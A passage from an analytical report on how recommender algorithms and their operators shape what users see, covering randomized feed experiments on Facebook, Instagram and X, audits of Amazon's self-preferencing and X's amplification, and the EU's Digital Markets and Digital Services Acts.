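Because editors did better with new readers and on days of surprising news, they could fill the slot in those cases, and the algorithm could fill it for regular readers the rest of the time. The best combination would raise clicks by up to 13%, according to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (Kizielewicz, 2023), a Carnegie Mellon University account of the study's final version. It also reports that experienced editors did better against the algorithm than inexperienced ones. The researchers tested only one algorithm and caution that the results may apply only to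 news sites funded by advertising.

Claussen and colleagues found that the algorithm narrowed the range of subjects each person read about. The effect grew as readers returned and was stronger for those who already read about few subjects. A newspaper that wants a football fan to come across an election story now and then therefore has a reason to keep editors, even if it loses some clicks.

Automation can cost smaller publishers more than it earns them. Under the researchers' optimistic assumptions, a site needs about 47.5 million clicks a month to cover one data scientist's salary, and only about the top 25 sites in Germany had that many. A small site already employs people who know its stories and can arrange its homepage in minutes.

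People also have a role in recommending new items. Before Netflix releases a film, there is no viewing data for it, so a model trained only on such data can't predict who will like it. To address this, Zielnicki and colleagues extend their model to use descriptions of each title, including labels written by people. The labelers' judgment of what a film is like affects which viewers the model predicts will enjoy it, though they don't choose what anyone sees.

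Software may be catching up with editors on new material. The German algorithm used only a story's category and records of who had clicked on what. Meta's language models analyse the content of a post, and the company says its largest ranking models can now identify good new Reels as soon as they appear. More than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old in the second quarter of 2026, over twice the share a year earlier. An editor's advantage on a day of surprising news may therefore be smaller than it was in 2018. Meta's figures don't show whether it is, because they compare its new software with its old software and not with editors.

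## Experiments that change the ranking users see

Operators keep automated ranking for the clicks and viewing time it brings. Its effect on what people think is harder to measure, because people who see different feeds usually differ in other ways too. A conservative, for example, sees conservative posts partly because she follows conservative accounts. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random, so that later differences between the groups come from the feed or from chance. A large randomized experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Two later experiments on X found small effects.

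### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues compared algorithmic and chronological feeds during the 2020 US presidential election. An algorithmic feed follows a recommender system's predictions, and a chronological feed shows the newest posts first. Academics and Meta's own researchers recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds. There were around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some kept the usual algorithmic feed and others got a chronological one.

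People spent less time on Facebook with the chronological feed. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that volunteers with the usual feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37% more. The chronological group's time was therefore about 21% lower (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The news report gives a fall of around half, and Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives 73%, but neither matches the team's own figures. Iyer also reports that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so competitors gained some of the time Meta lost.

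The contents of the feed changed as well:

| Kind of post | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Yet after three months the groups didn't differ significantly in political knowledge, positions on issues or self-reported voting. Affective polarization, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party, didn't change detectably either. Two related experiments on Facebook removed reshared posts in one case and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the other. Neither changed attitudes measurably, although people who saw no reshares knew less about the news.

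The academics leading the project suggested that three months may have been too short, that people had already used these services for years, or that they also got information elsewhere. Iyer adds that the chronological group still saw posts by friends who used the algorithmic feed. Every experiment that changes only some people's feeds has a related limitation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that a ranking also influences what people post. Giving some readers a chronological feed, for example, would not have relieved the pressure on publishers that BuzzFeed's head described in 2018.

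### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's emergency measures against election misinformation were in force for much of Guess and colleagues' experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the comparison group was therefore not seeing Facebook's ordinary feed, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

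The objection mainly concerns misinformation. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which readers could take to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, and they attribute the drop at least partly to the emergency measures.

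If the measures caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown roughly 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76). That is 22% less, rather than 41% less. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop.

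Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and they had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different ones. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, a professor and the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open with the researchers. The editor decided that no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

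The experiment is a fair test of the effect of leaving the feed Facebook ran in autumn 2020, but a poor guide to its feed in an ordinary year. The criticism is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they believed. They also warn that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm because researchers were watching. There is no sign that this happened in 2020, when staff had prepared the measures for the election itself.

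### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed ("Following"). *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and did not need X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

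About three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the rest on the chronological one. This allowed the researchers to measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. These are the changes, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
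|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. Turning the algorithm on moved a combined index of all the policy and news questions 0.12 standard deviations to the right. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

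The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and plausible values for the change in issue priorities range from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people said they supported. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the University of St. Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

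### Why turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect

Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back to the left. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, it changed the combined index by only 0.02 standard deviations, and still to the right. A small sample doesn't explain this result, because more than three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of the original rightward shift of 0.12.

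Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They recorded the first 100 posts in the chronological and algorithmic feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts by political activists was also higher in the algorithmic feed (27.3%, against 21.5%), while the share by news organisations was lower (11.3%, against 26.7%). Liberal posts made up about a third of each feed, outnumbering conservative posts in both.

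Some people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow the conservative activists they saw there. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. Users who follow an activist they discovered through the algorithm will still see that activist's posts after turning the algorithm off.

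This may also help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, because Guess and colleagues only tested turning the algorithm off. By 2020 their volunteers could have spent years following pages and joining groups that Facebook's software had recommended.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry itself. The researchers assigned feeds at random, but participants chose whom to follow, so the new accounts may not be what changed their opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more educated on average than those on the default. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but a trait the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could still matter. Many of these users had presumably seen X's algorithmic feed before opting out, so the experiment didn't measure a first encounter. A more direct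 test would randomly select some participants, remove the accounts they had found through the algorithm from their chronological feeds, and see whether their views changed.

### Re-ordering X's feed from outside

Switching between two feeds changes thousands of posts at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed the position of only one kind of post. *Science* published their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025 under a different title.

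Participants installed a browser extension that could alter web pages as they loaded. Each time a participant opened X's algorithmic feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, which was about one post in ten. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which added about three seconds to the first load.

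The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. It lasted ten days, and the extension left the feed alone for the first three. One part of the study tested the effect of moving flagged posts far down the feed, and another tested the effect of adding more of them. Each part had its own control group. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

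| Treatment | Participants, including controls | Change in flagged posts seen | Change in warmth | Range of plausible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More flagged posts | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes with about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes two degrees on a 100-degree scale sound larger, and both uncertainty ranges nearly include zero. Oddly, removing nearly all the flagged posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The two effects may differ, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell, so the study can't show how much each additional post matters.

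In surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer of these posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. The effect was no longer detectable the day after the experiment. Likes, reposts and time spent on X didn't change significantly, but the study was too small to rule out changes that would matter to a company. For example, the share of posts that people reposted was 0.52% in one control group and 1.07% in its treatment group, but the difference wasn't significant.

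Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on a larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One added news from credible sources, for example, and another favoured posts that a language model predicted would interest both Democrats and Republicans.

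Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Users also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The evidence is modest because only three of the ten outcomes the researchers tested changed significantly. If all ten were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one appearing significant by luck. Fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey.

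The 2020 experiment could have missed an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations. Although it found no detectable effect on Facebook, the actual effect there may have been similar to the small effect found in these later studies.

### What this means for an operator's power

Of these experiments, Piccardi and colleagues' is the closest to what an operator might do deliberately. The extension in effect applied a rule-level intervention to the flagged posts. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. An operator could write a similar rule, apply it to phones as well as desktop browsers, and keep it in place for years. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a company made such changes for everyone, because people would adapt what they post, which is plausible but untested.

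The same change may have different effects on different services. About half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook in 2020. X's algorithm also showed more political content than a chronological feed, while Facebook's showed less. X has since rewritten its ranking system, so the 2023 experiment does not establish whether its current feed influences people, or in which direction.

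These findings don't show whether X's managers wanted to move opinion to the right. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes engaging posts, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. The timing gives his explanation some support. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, and they ran their own experiment about a year before he endorsed Trump. Establishing intent would require records of who chose the ranking's goals and why.

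### Who can run these experiments

Operators can test ranking changes on their own users whenever they like. Outsiders usually need the company's help to do this and rarely get it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

In the 2020 project, Meta could change feeds inside its own apps and supply data on how 208 million American adults encountered political news. It could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Wagner still concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", though he also called the studies rigorous and ethical.

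Gauthier and colleagues needed their participants' consent and a university ethics committee's approval, but not X's permission. The tradeoff was that they could compare only the two feeds X offered, and for most participants they had to rely on self-reports of which feed people had used. X could prevent the study from being repeated by removing the choice between feeds, so this kind of research depends on the controls a company gives its users.

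Extensions let researchers test rankings that no company offers. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that changes what people see on Reddit, and its developers tested it with 219 participants. But the extensions in the X experiments worked only in desktop browsers, while many people use social networks on their phones. On one of the two recruitment sites Piccardi and colleagues used, only 1,753 of the 4,293 people who began the screening installed the extension and opened X. The researchers also could not access all of X's posts, so they had to take the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

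Researchers can also use a network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. On Bluesky, they can build their own feeds and assign people to them. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady (2026) proposed to do this with 1,600 participants. One of the journal's referees objected that people with new, anonymous accounts and no friends on the network would not behave as they normally do. Another warned that the sample was too small, because field experiments typically find effects on attitudes well below 0.1 standard deviations.

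Researchers who run experiments without the company's help also can't tell whether it changed its algorithm partway through. Academics often register their experiments in advance, but, as Bagchi and colleagues point out, companies don't register changes to their rankings. A browser extension can record that a feed contained fewer news stories in the second week than in the first, but it can't show whether there was less news or an engineer had changed a ranking weight.

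## What theory and outside audits show about operators' power

Sellers, musicians and politicians also depend on rankings, because people rarely look far down a list. An operator can use that dependence for its own ends, and outside researchers run audits to check whether it does. An audit is a test of a system by someone other than the team that runs it. Auditors usually see only the recommendations, so they may not be able to tell whether a pattern that suits the operator comes from its choices or from what users click on.

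### Recommendation power

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) joins two older ideas from law and economics. An operator has information power when it selects and orders the options users see, which influences what they notice, compare and choose. It has intermediation power when businesses depend on it to reach customers. A parcel company that every seller relies on has intermediation power, but it doesn't choose what customers see. A popular product reviewer influences what readers buy, but manufacturers can reach those readers without the reviewer. Recommendation power combines both kinds of power. When an operator with this power selects and orders options, it steers users' choices and also allocates the visibility that businesses need.

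Franck and Peitz compare operators' goals with a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. They explain in a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), that an unfiltered list would be a poor benchmark because selecting and ranking items is part of the service, since nobody wants to look through ten thousand backpacks in no particular order.

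They then name fifteen other objectives that could lead an operator away from independent advice, in three groups:

| Group | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain | Commission on other firms' sales; sales of the operator's own products; getting more money out of users; paid placement; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences | A shop lists its own batteries first |
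| Future gain | Keeping users engaged; shaping how they perceive the options; steering demand to suit operations; making users depend on related services; protecting the operator's position as a gateway | A booking site lowers a hotel that offers cheaper rooms on its own website |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; public welfare; safety and integrity | A social network demotes posts likely to incite violence |

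Some departures from independent advice are therefore desirable, and Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 belong in the last group. One design can also serve several objectives. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour viewing time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations for the change. One is that ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so viewing time was a better sign that people liked a video. The other is that longer viewing let YouTube show more advertisements. Both explanations may be true, and a record of what YouTube recommended before and after the change would fit either one.

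The companion paper distinguishes two ways recommendation power can do economic harm. Foreclosure weakens competition, either by diverting customers from the favoured product's rivals or by making other routes to customers less viable. Exploitation takes more money from users or businesses. An operator could, for instance, worsen its unpaid results so that sellers have to buy advertisements.

### Trading relevance for commission

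Franck and Peitz illustrate a recommendation with a simple scoring rule:

score = *v* − α*p*

Here *v* is the operator's estimate of what the item is worth to the user, *p* is the price, and α sets how much the price counts. With α at 1, the operator ranks items by what the buyer gains. With α at 0, it ignores price. Even an operator that gave equal weight to buyers' and sellers' gains would ignore price if all sellers had the same costs, because a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers, so ignoring price isn't necessarily exploitation.

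An operator that wants to raise its own earnings can add a term for them. In an invented example, a shopping site keeps α at 1 and adds the amount it earns on each sale, *m*, multiplied by a weight β:

score = *v* − *p* + β*m*

A shopper searches the site for a desk lamp and finds three:

| | Lamp A | Lamp B | The site's own lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the shopper | $40 | $38 | $36 |
| Price | $28 | $30 | $29 |
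| Shopper's gain | $12 | $8 | $7 |
| Site's earnings on a sale | $2.80 | $6 | $9 |
| Score with β at 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Score with β at 0.5 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Score with β at 1.5 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 20.5 |

With β at 0.5, the ranking already favors the site's interests, but lamp A still comes first. The site's own lamp moves into first place once β passes about 0.81. At β = 1.5, the site's lamp is first and lamp A, the best choice for the shopper, is last. If she buys the top lamp, she is $5 worse off than with lamp A, and the site earns $6.20 more. She may never find out, because she has still bought a decent lamp for less than it is worth to her.

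The site risks losing the sale by putting its own lamp on top. If 60% of shoppers buy when lamp A is on top, the site earns $1.68 per shopper. It earns more with its own lamp on top as long as at least about 19% buy. Lost sales alone would therefore deter it only if the worse recommendation drove away more than two-thirds of its buyers, though it also has to consider whether shoppers will come back.

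An auditor who finds the site's own lamp ranked first still can't observe β. The operator could reply that it estimates a higher *v* than the auditor does because the lamp arrives sooner or breaks less often.

### Amazon's own brands

Self-preferencing means that an operator ranks its own products or content above comparable ones from others. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) looked for it on Amazon's Indian site in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, collecting the recommendations on the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. Each page could carry two lists of similar products. Amazon based one on what other customers had viewed in the same session, and labeled the other "Sponsored products related to this item".

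Dash and colleagues treated the browsing-based list as an unbiased record of customers' behaviour and measured how far the sponsored list departed from it. They used one account and one internet address to limit differences caused by personalisation. In both categories, at least 94% of Amazon's own products appeared in the sponsored list of some other product. More than half of other companies' products never did. The researchers also simulated a shopper who moves between product pages by clicking on recommendations, mostly those near the front of each list. On every measure, the sponsored recommendations favoured Amazon's brands more than the browsing-based ones did.

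Both lists concern the same products on the same site, so comparing them removes part of the influence of users' behaviour. But the browsing-based list isn't neutral, because customers are more likely to view a product that Amazon has promoted. The sponsored list also leaves out small sellers that buy no advertisements, so comparing Amazon with other large brands that advertise heavily would be a fairer test. The sample included only roughly 160 Amazon backpacks (1.5% of the backpacks) and 16 Amazon battery products (0.3% of the batteries).

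The audit could not establish whether Amazon's brands pay for these places. When a committee of the US Congress asked in 2019, Amazon replied that it decides how to use the space in its stores mainly by what customers will find helpful, and that it gives up advertising fees when it doesn't sell the space to others. So Amazon can reserve places for itself, and only Amazon knows how much it gives up in fees. In a survey of more than 2,000 Amazon customers that Dash and colleagues cite, half did not realise that product pages contained advertisements.

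Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, in the later study *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded real shoppers' Amazon searches in the United States and found that Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable characteristics. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives to sponsored products. This is better evidence of self-preferencing than the Indian audit provides, but shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons that the data doesn't include.

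In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), the same three economists tested how much shoppers value Amazon's brands. In 2023, 1,579 Americans installed a browser extension and chose products on Amazon in six product categories. To give participants a reason to pick things they wanted, the researchers bought a random third of the participants one of the items they had picked. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one group and an equal number of randomly chosen products from another, while a third group saw the normal site.

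Hiding Amazon's brands cut their share of choices from 9% to 2%. People instead picked products with about the same price and star rating but roughly a third fewer reviews. They did not search longer or visit other retailers more. Farronato and colleagues used these choices to build a model of demand, which predicts that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. Batteries, one of the two products in the Indian audit, were among the categories with the largest losses. Moving the brands down to the positions that their characteristics would justify slightly reduced shoppers' surplus, because a substantial minority prefer these brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

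This is the best evidence that an operator can favour its own products without making the average shopper worse off. It doesn't show that the practice is harmless. The extension randomly changed whether people saw Amazon's brands, not how high they ranked, so the result for demotion comes from the model. The model lets rival sellers change their prices, but not improve their products, enter the market or give up. Franck and Peitz warn that allowing for such responses can even turn an estimated benefit into a harm. A battery maker that leaves Amazon after two years on the third page of results would not show up in an eight-week study. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the three had completed the research.)

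### Spotify's playlists

On Spotify, employees choose the songs for some of the most popular playlists, so the operator's decision is easier to identify than on Amazon. In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel measured the effect of these choices by tracking songs' daily streams as the songs joined and left major playlists. Being added to Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers at the time, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams, which they valued at between $116,000 and $163,000. Being added to New Music Friday, a weekly list of new releases, also made a song considerably more likely to succeed.

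Comparing a song with itself just before and after the change largely separates the playlist's effect from the song's existing popularity. The comparison works less well if Spotify's editors are good at adding songs that are about to become more popular anyway. The study measures how much an editor's choice is worth to a musician, but not whether editors chose songs they expected listeners to enjoy or songs that suited Spotify.

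### Musk's visibility in July 2024

In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024), Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared Elon Musk's posts with those of other prominent accounts. They found a sudden change in engagement with his posts around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, well beyond the changes for the other accounts. In a second comparison, Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts.

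A gunman had tried to kill Trump on the same day, and the endorsement was news, so many people had a reason to look for Musk's posts. Comparing him with other accounts controls for a general rise in the use of X, but not for a rise in interest in Musk. The Republican accounts' extra views without extra likes fit a change in ranking somewhat better, though more people may have been reading without responding. The boost that Musk's posts reportedly received in 2023 makes it reasonable to suspect a ranking change, but confirming one would require X's ranking settings from that week.

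The wider evidence that X favours the political right is open to similar doubts. Bekavac and Mayer note that Twitter's own researchers found more amplification of the mainstream right than of the left in six of seven countries. One explanation is that users were mocking conservatives. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, ranked members of Congress in 2021 by how regularly their tweets were "ratioed", which usually means drawing far more replies than likes or reposts. Two Democrats who had blocked their party's plans came first, and the next 18 were all Republicans. A formula that rewards replies would have promoted these tweets even if nobody at Twitter favoured the politicians who wrote them. Jacobin's *Why Is X Showing Me Ben Shapiro Posts?* (2024) raises the further possibility that liberals were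 leaving the site, and concludes that nobody can give a firm answer without X's data.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by running synthetic accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 such accounts that ran on X during the 2024 US election. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarizing content. It also amplified right-leaning content for accounts of every political leaning, which suggests that X was not just giving conservatives what they wanted. This design controls what each account does, but the ranking model had already learned from millions of real people. The result could therefore reflect a rule that someone at X wrote, or a model that had learned what provokes Americans in general.

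### Posts that clash with users' values

An audit published in August 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues), gets further in separating the two because it also measured how people responded to what they saw. It covered 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that collected both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, and they filled in a standard questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance and tradition. The researchers then rated the posts on the same values.

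Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with those values. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers trace this to replies. People did not follow accounts they disagreed with, and most of the posts they liked fitted their values, but they often replied to posts they objected to. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes.

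On this account, users write the angry replies, but the operator decides how much a reply counts. The operator had alternatives, and Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes one, an extension from the same team that re-orders a feed by the values a user states. Epstein concedes, however, that this could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

The study was observational, so it did not test whether changing the weight on replies would remove the clash. It also measured clashes with a person's values, which are not the same as the "ragebait" in headlines. A calm post in favour of stricter policing can clash with a reader's values without being written to provoke anyone.

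The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, but the reason is less certain. In their article, the researchers attribute the difference to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. But Epstein told Gault that there could simply be more right-wing content on X, and that he did not want to speculate. The algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, rules and safety, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. If Democrats put more weight on the second set of values, this would give them a larger mismatch however they replied. The results from the synthetic accounts offer some support for a difference in treatment, since X amplified toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts and had no significant effect for right-leaning ones.

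Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since said more about the operator's part than the audit could establish. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that "we were aware" of the problem. He said that in July 2026 X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this greatly reduced the problem. If he meant the rule for mutual follows in the August code, the real increase is fourfold. That rule raises friends' posts above a stranger's provocative post without lowering the stranger's score, so it would do little for someone with few mutual follows. X has not formally responded to the study.

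### The case that the power is limited

Defenders of operators have good arguments. Someone has to choose what users see, and even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Shops also promoted their own brands long before the internet. Farronato and colleagues report that such brands account for almost 20% of products sold in physical retail, compared with 2.5% in their participants' Amazon orders. If the practice is normal in a supermarket, critics need to explain why it is worse online.

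They answer that the largest platforms have more market power, which depends on whether people can leave. A shopper can compare prices on another site in a minute, but a student whose classmates all use Instagram can't replace it so easily, as the experiments on collective traps found. Rivals also protect users better than they protect businesses. If most battery buyers shop on Amazon, a battery maker has to sell there even if five other sites would treat it better.

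Operators have to keep recommendations relevant, because recommending bad products or dull videos loses them business, but they still have some freedom in what they recommend. In the Netflix model, replacing personal recommendations with a list of popular titles reduced engagement by 12%, so an operator could presumably favour a few titles slightly while losing very little engagement. Users also have to notice a change before they can react to it. Most participants noticed nothing when Piccardi and colleagues re-ordered their feeds, and a shopper who is sold a slightly worse lamp has no reason to complain.

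These arguments are strongest for shops and film services, where people can judge what they get and go elsewhere. They are much weaker for political influence on a social network, because readers can't easily tell which posts they would otherwise have seen.

### What the Digital Markets Act restricts

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses part of this power. It sets rules in advance for a few very large companies, instead of punishing harm afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Markets Act*). These companies, which the Act calls gatekeepers, include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

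A company that meets three size thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it can show otherwise. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has challenged its designation. On 15 October 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court, Advocate General Biondi, proposed that the court dismiss the appeal. According to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), he would require a company to rebut the presumption with "a high degree of plausibility", which is more than raising doubts but less than near-certainty. The opinion does not bind the court, and it covers only part of ByteDance's case.

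Article 6(5) prohibits self-preferencing, which means a gatekeeper may not treat its own products and services more favourably in ranking than similar ones from others. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. CERRE's *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA* (2022) traces the issue to earlier disputes over Amazon's marketplace, Google's search and shopping services, and the app stores of Google and Apple.

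Suppose the shopping site in the lamp example is a gatekeeper. To comply, it scores its own lamp as if it earned only the 10% commission it charges on lamp A. With β still at 1.5, the lamp's score falls from 20.5 to about 11.4. Lamp B now ranks first with 17.0, because its seller pays the site a higher commission. The shopper gains $8 from lamp B instead of $7 from the site's lamp, but she would have gained $12 from lamp A. The seller of lamp A could not complain of self-preferencing, because the site no longer favours its own product, but could still argue that ranking by commission is unfair or discriminatory.

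The DMA protects certain choices by users and certain access rights of businesses, and it stops a gatekeeper from designing its recommendations to get around those protections. Franck and Peitz conclude that it does not regulate recommendation power as such. Most of the fifteen objectives they list can still guide a ranking. A social network isn't favouring its own product over a similar one when it gives replies more weight to keep people engaged, or when it promotes one party's politicians.

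To enforce the ban, regulators must judge which products are "similar", so they face the same difficulty as auditors in telling favouritism from quality, although they can demand internal records that auditors cannot. If demoting Amazon's brands slightly hurts shoppers in the short run, as Farronato and colleagues estimate from their experiment, the case for Article 6(5) has to rest on fair access for other sellers and on the products they might develop if they could reach customers.

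## What the law requires of operators in Europe and China

The Digital Markets Act protects businesses that depend on a ranking, while the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers harm to the people who see it. The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to the largest services. Software can still rank every item, but people at the company must explain how it works, look for the harm it could do, reduce that harm and let outsiders check.

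### Five duties

| Duty | What someone at the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Write down the main ranking criteria and why some count more than others |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Judge how severe and how likely each harm is, every year and before launching any feature that could have a critical effect |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Choose reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the recommender system |
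| Independent audit (Article 37) | Give an outside auditor data and access once a year, then act on its recommendations or explain why not |
| Data access (Article 40) | Explain the algorithm's design and testing to regulators, and supply data to approved researchers |

The disclosure duty covers all but the smallest platforms. Its wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires operators to state the "main parameters" in plain language but does not require any numbers. An operator whose terms already describe replies as the strongest signal could therefore raise the weight on replies from 2 to 10, as in the earlier example, without changing those terms.

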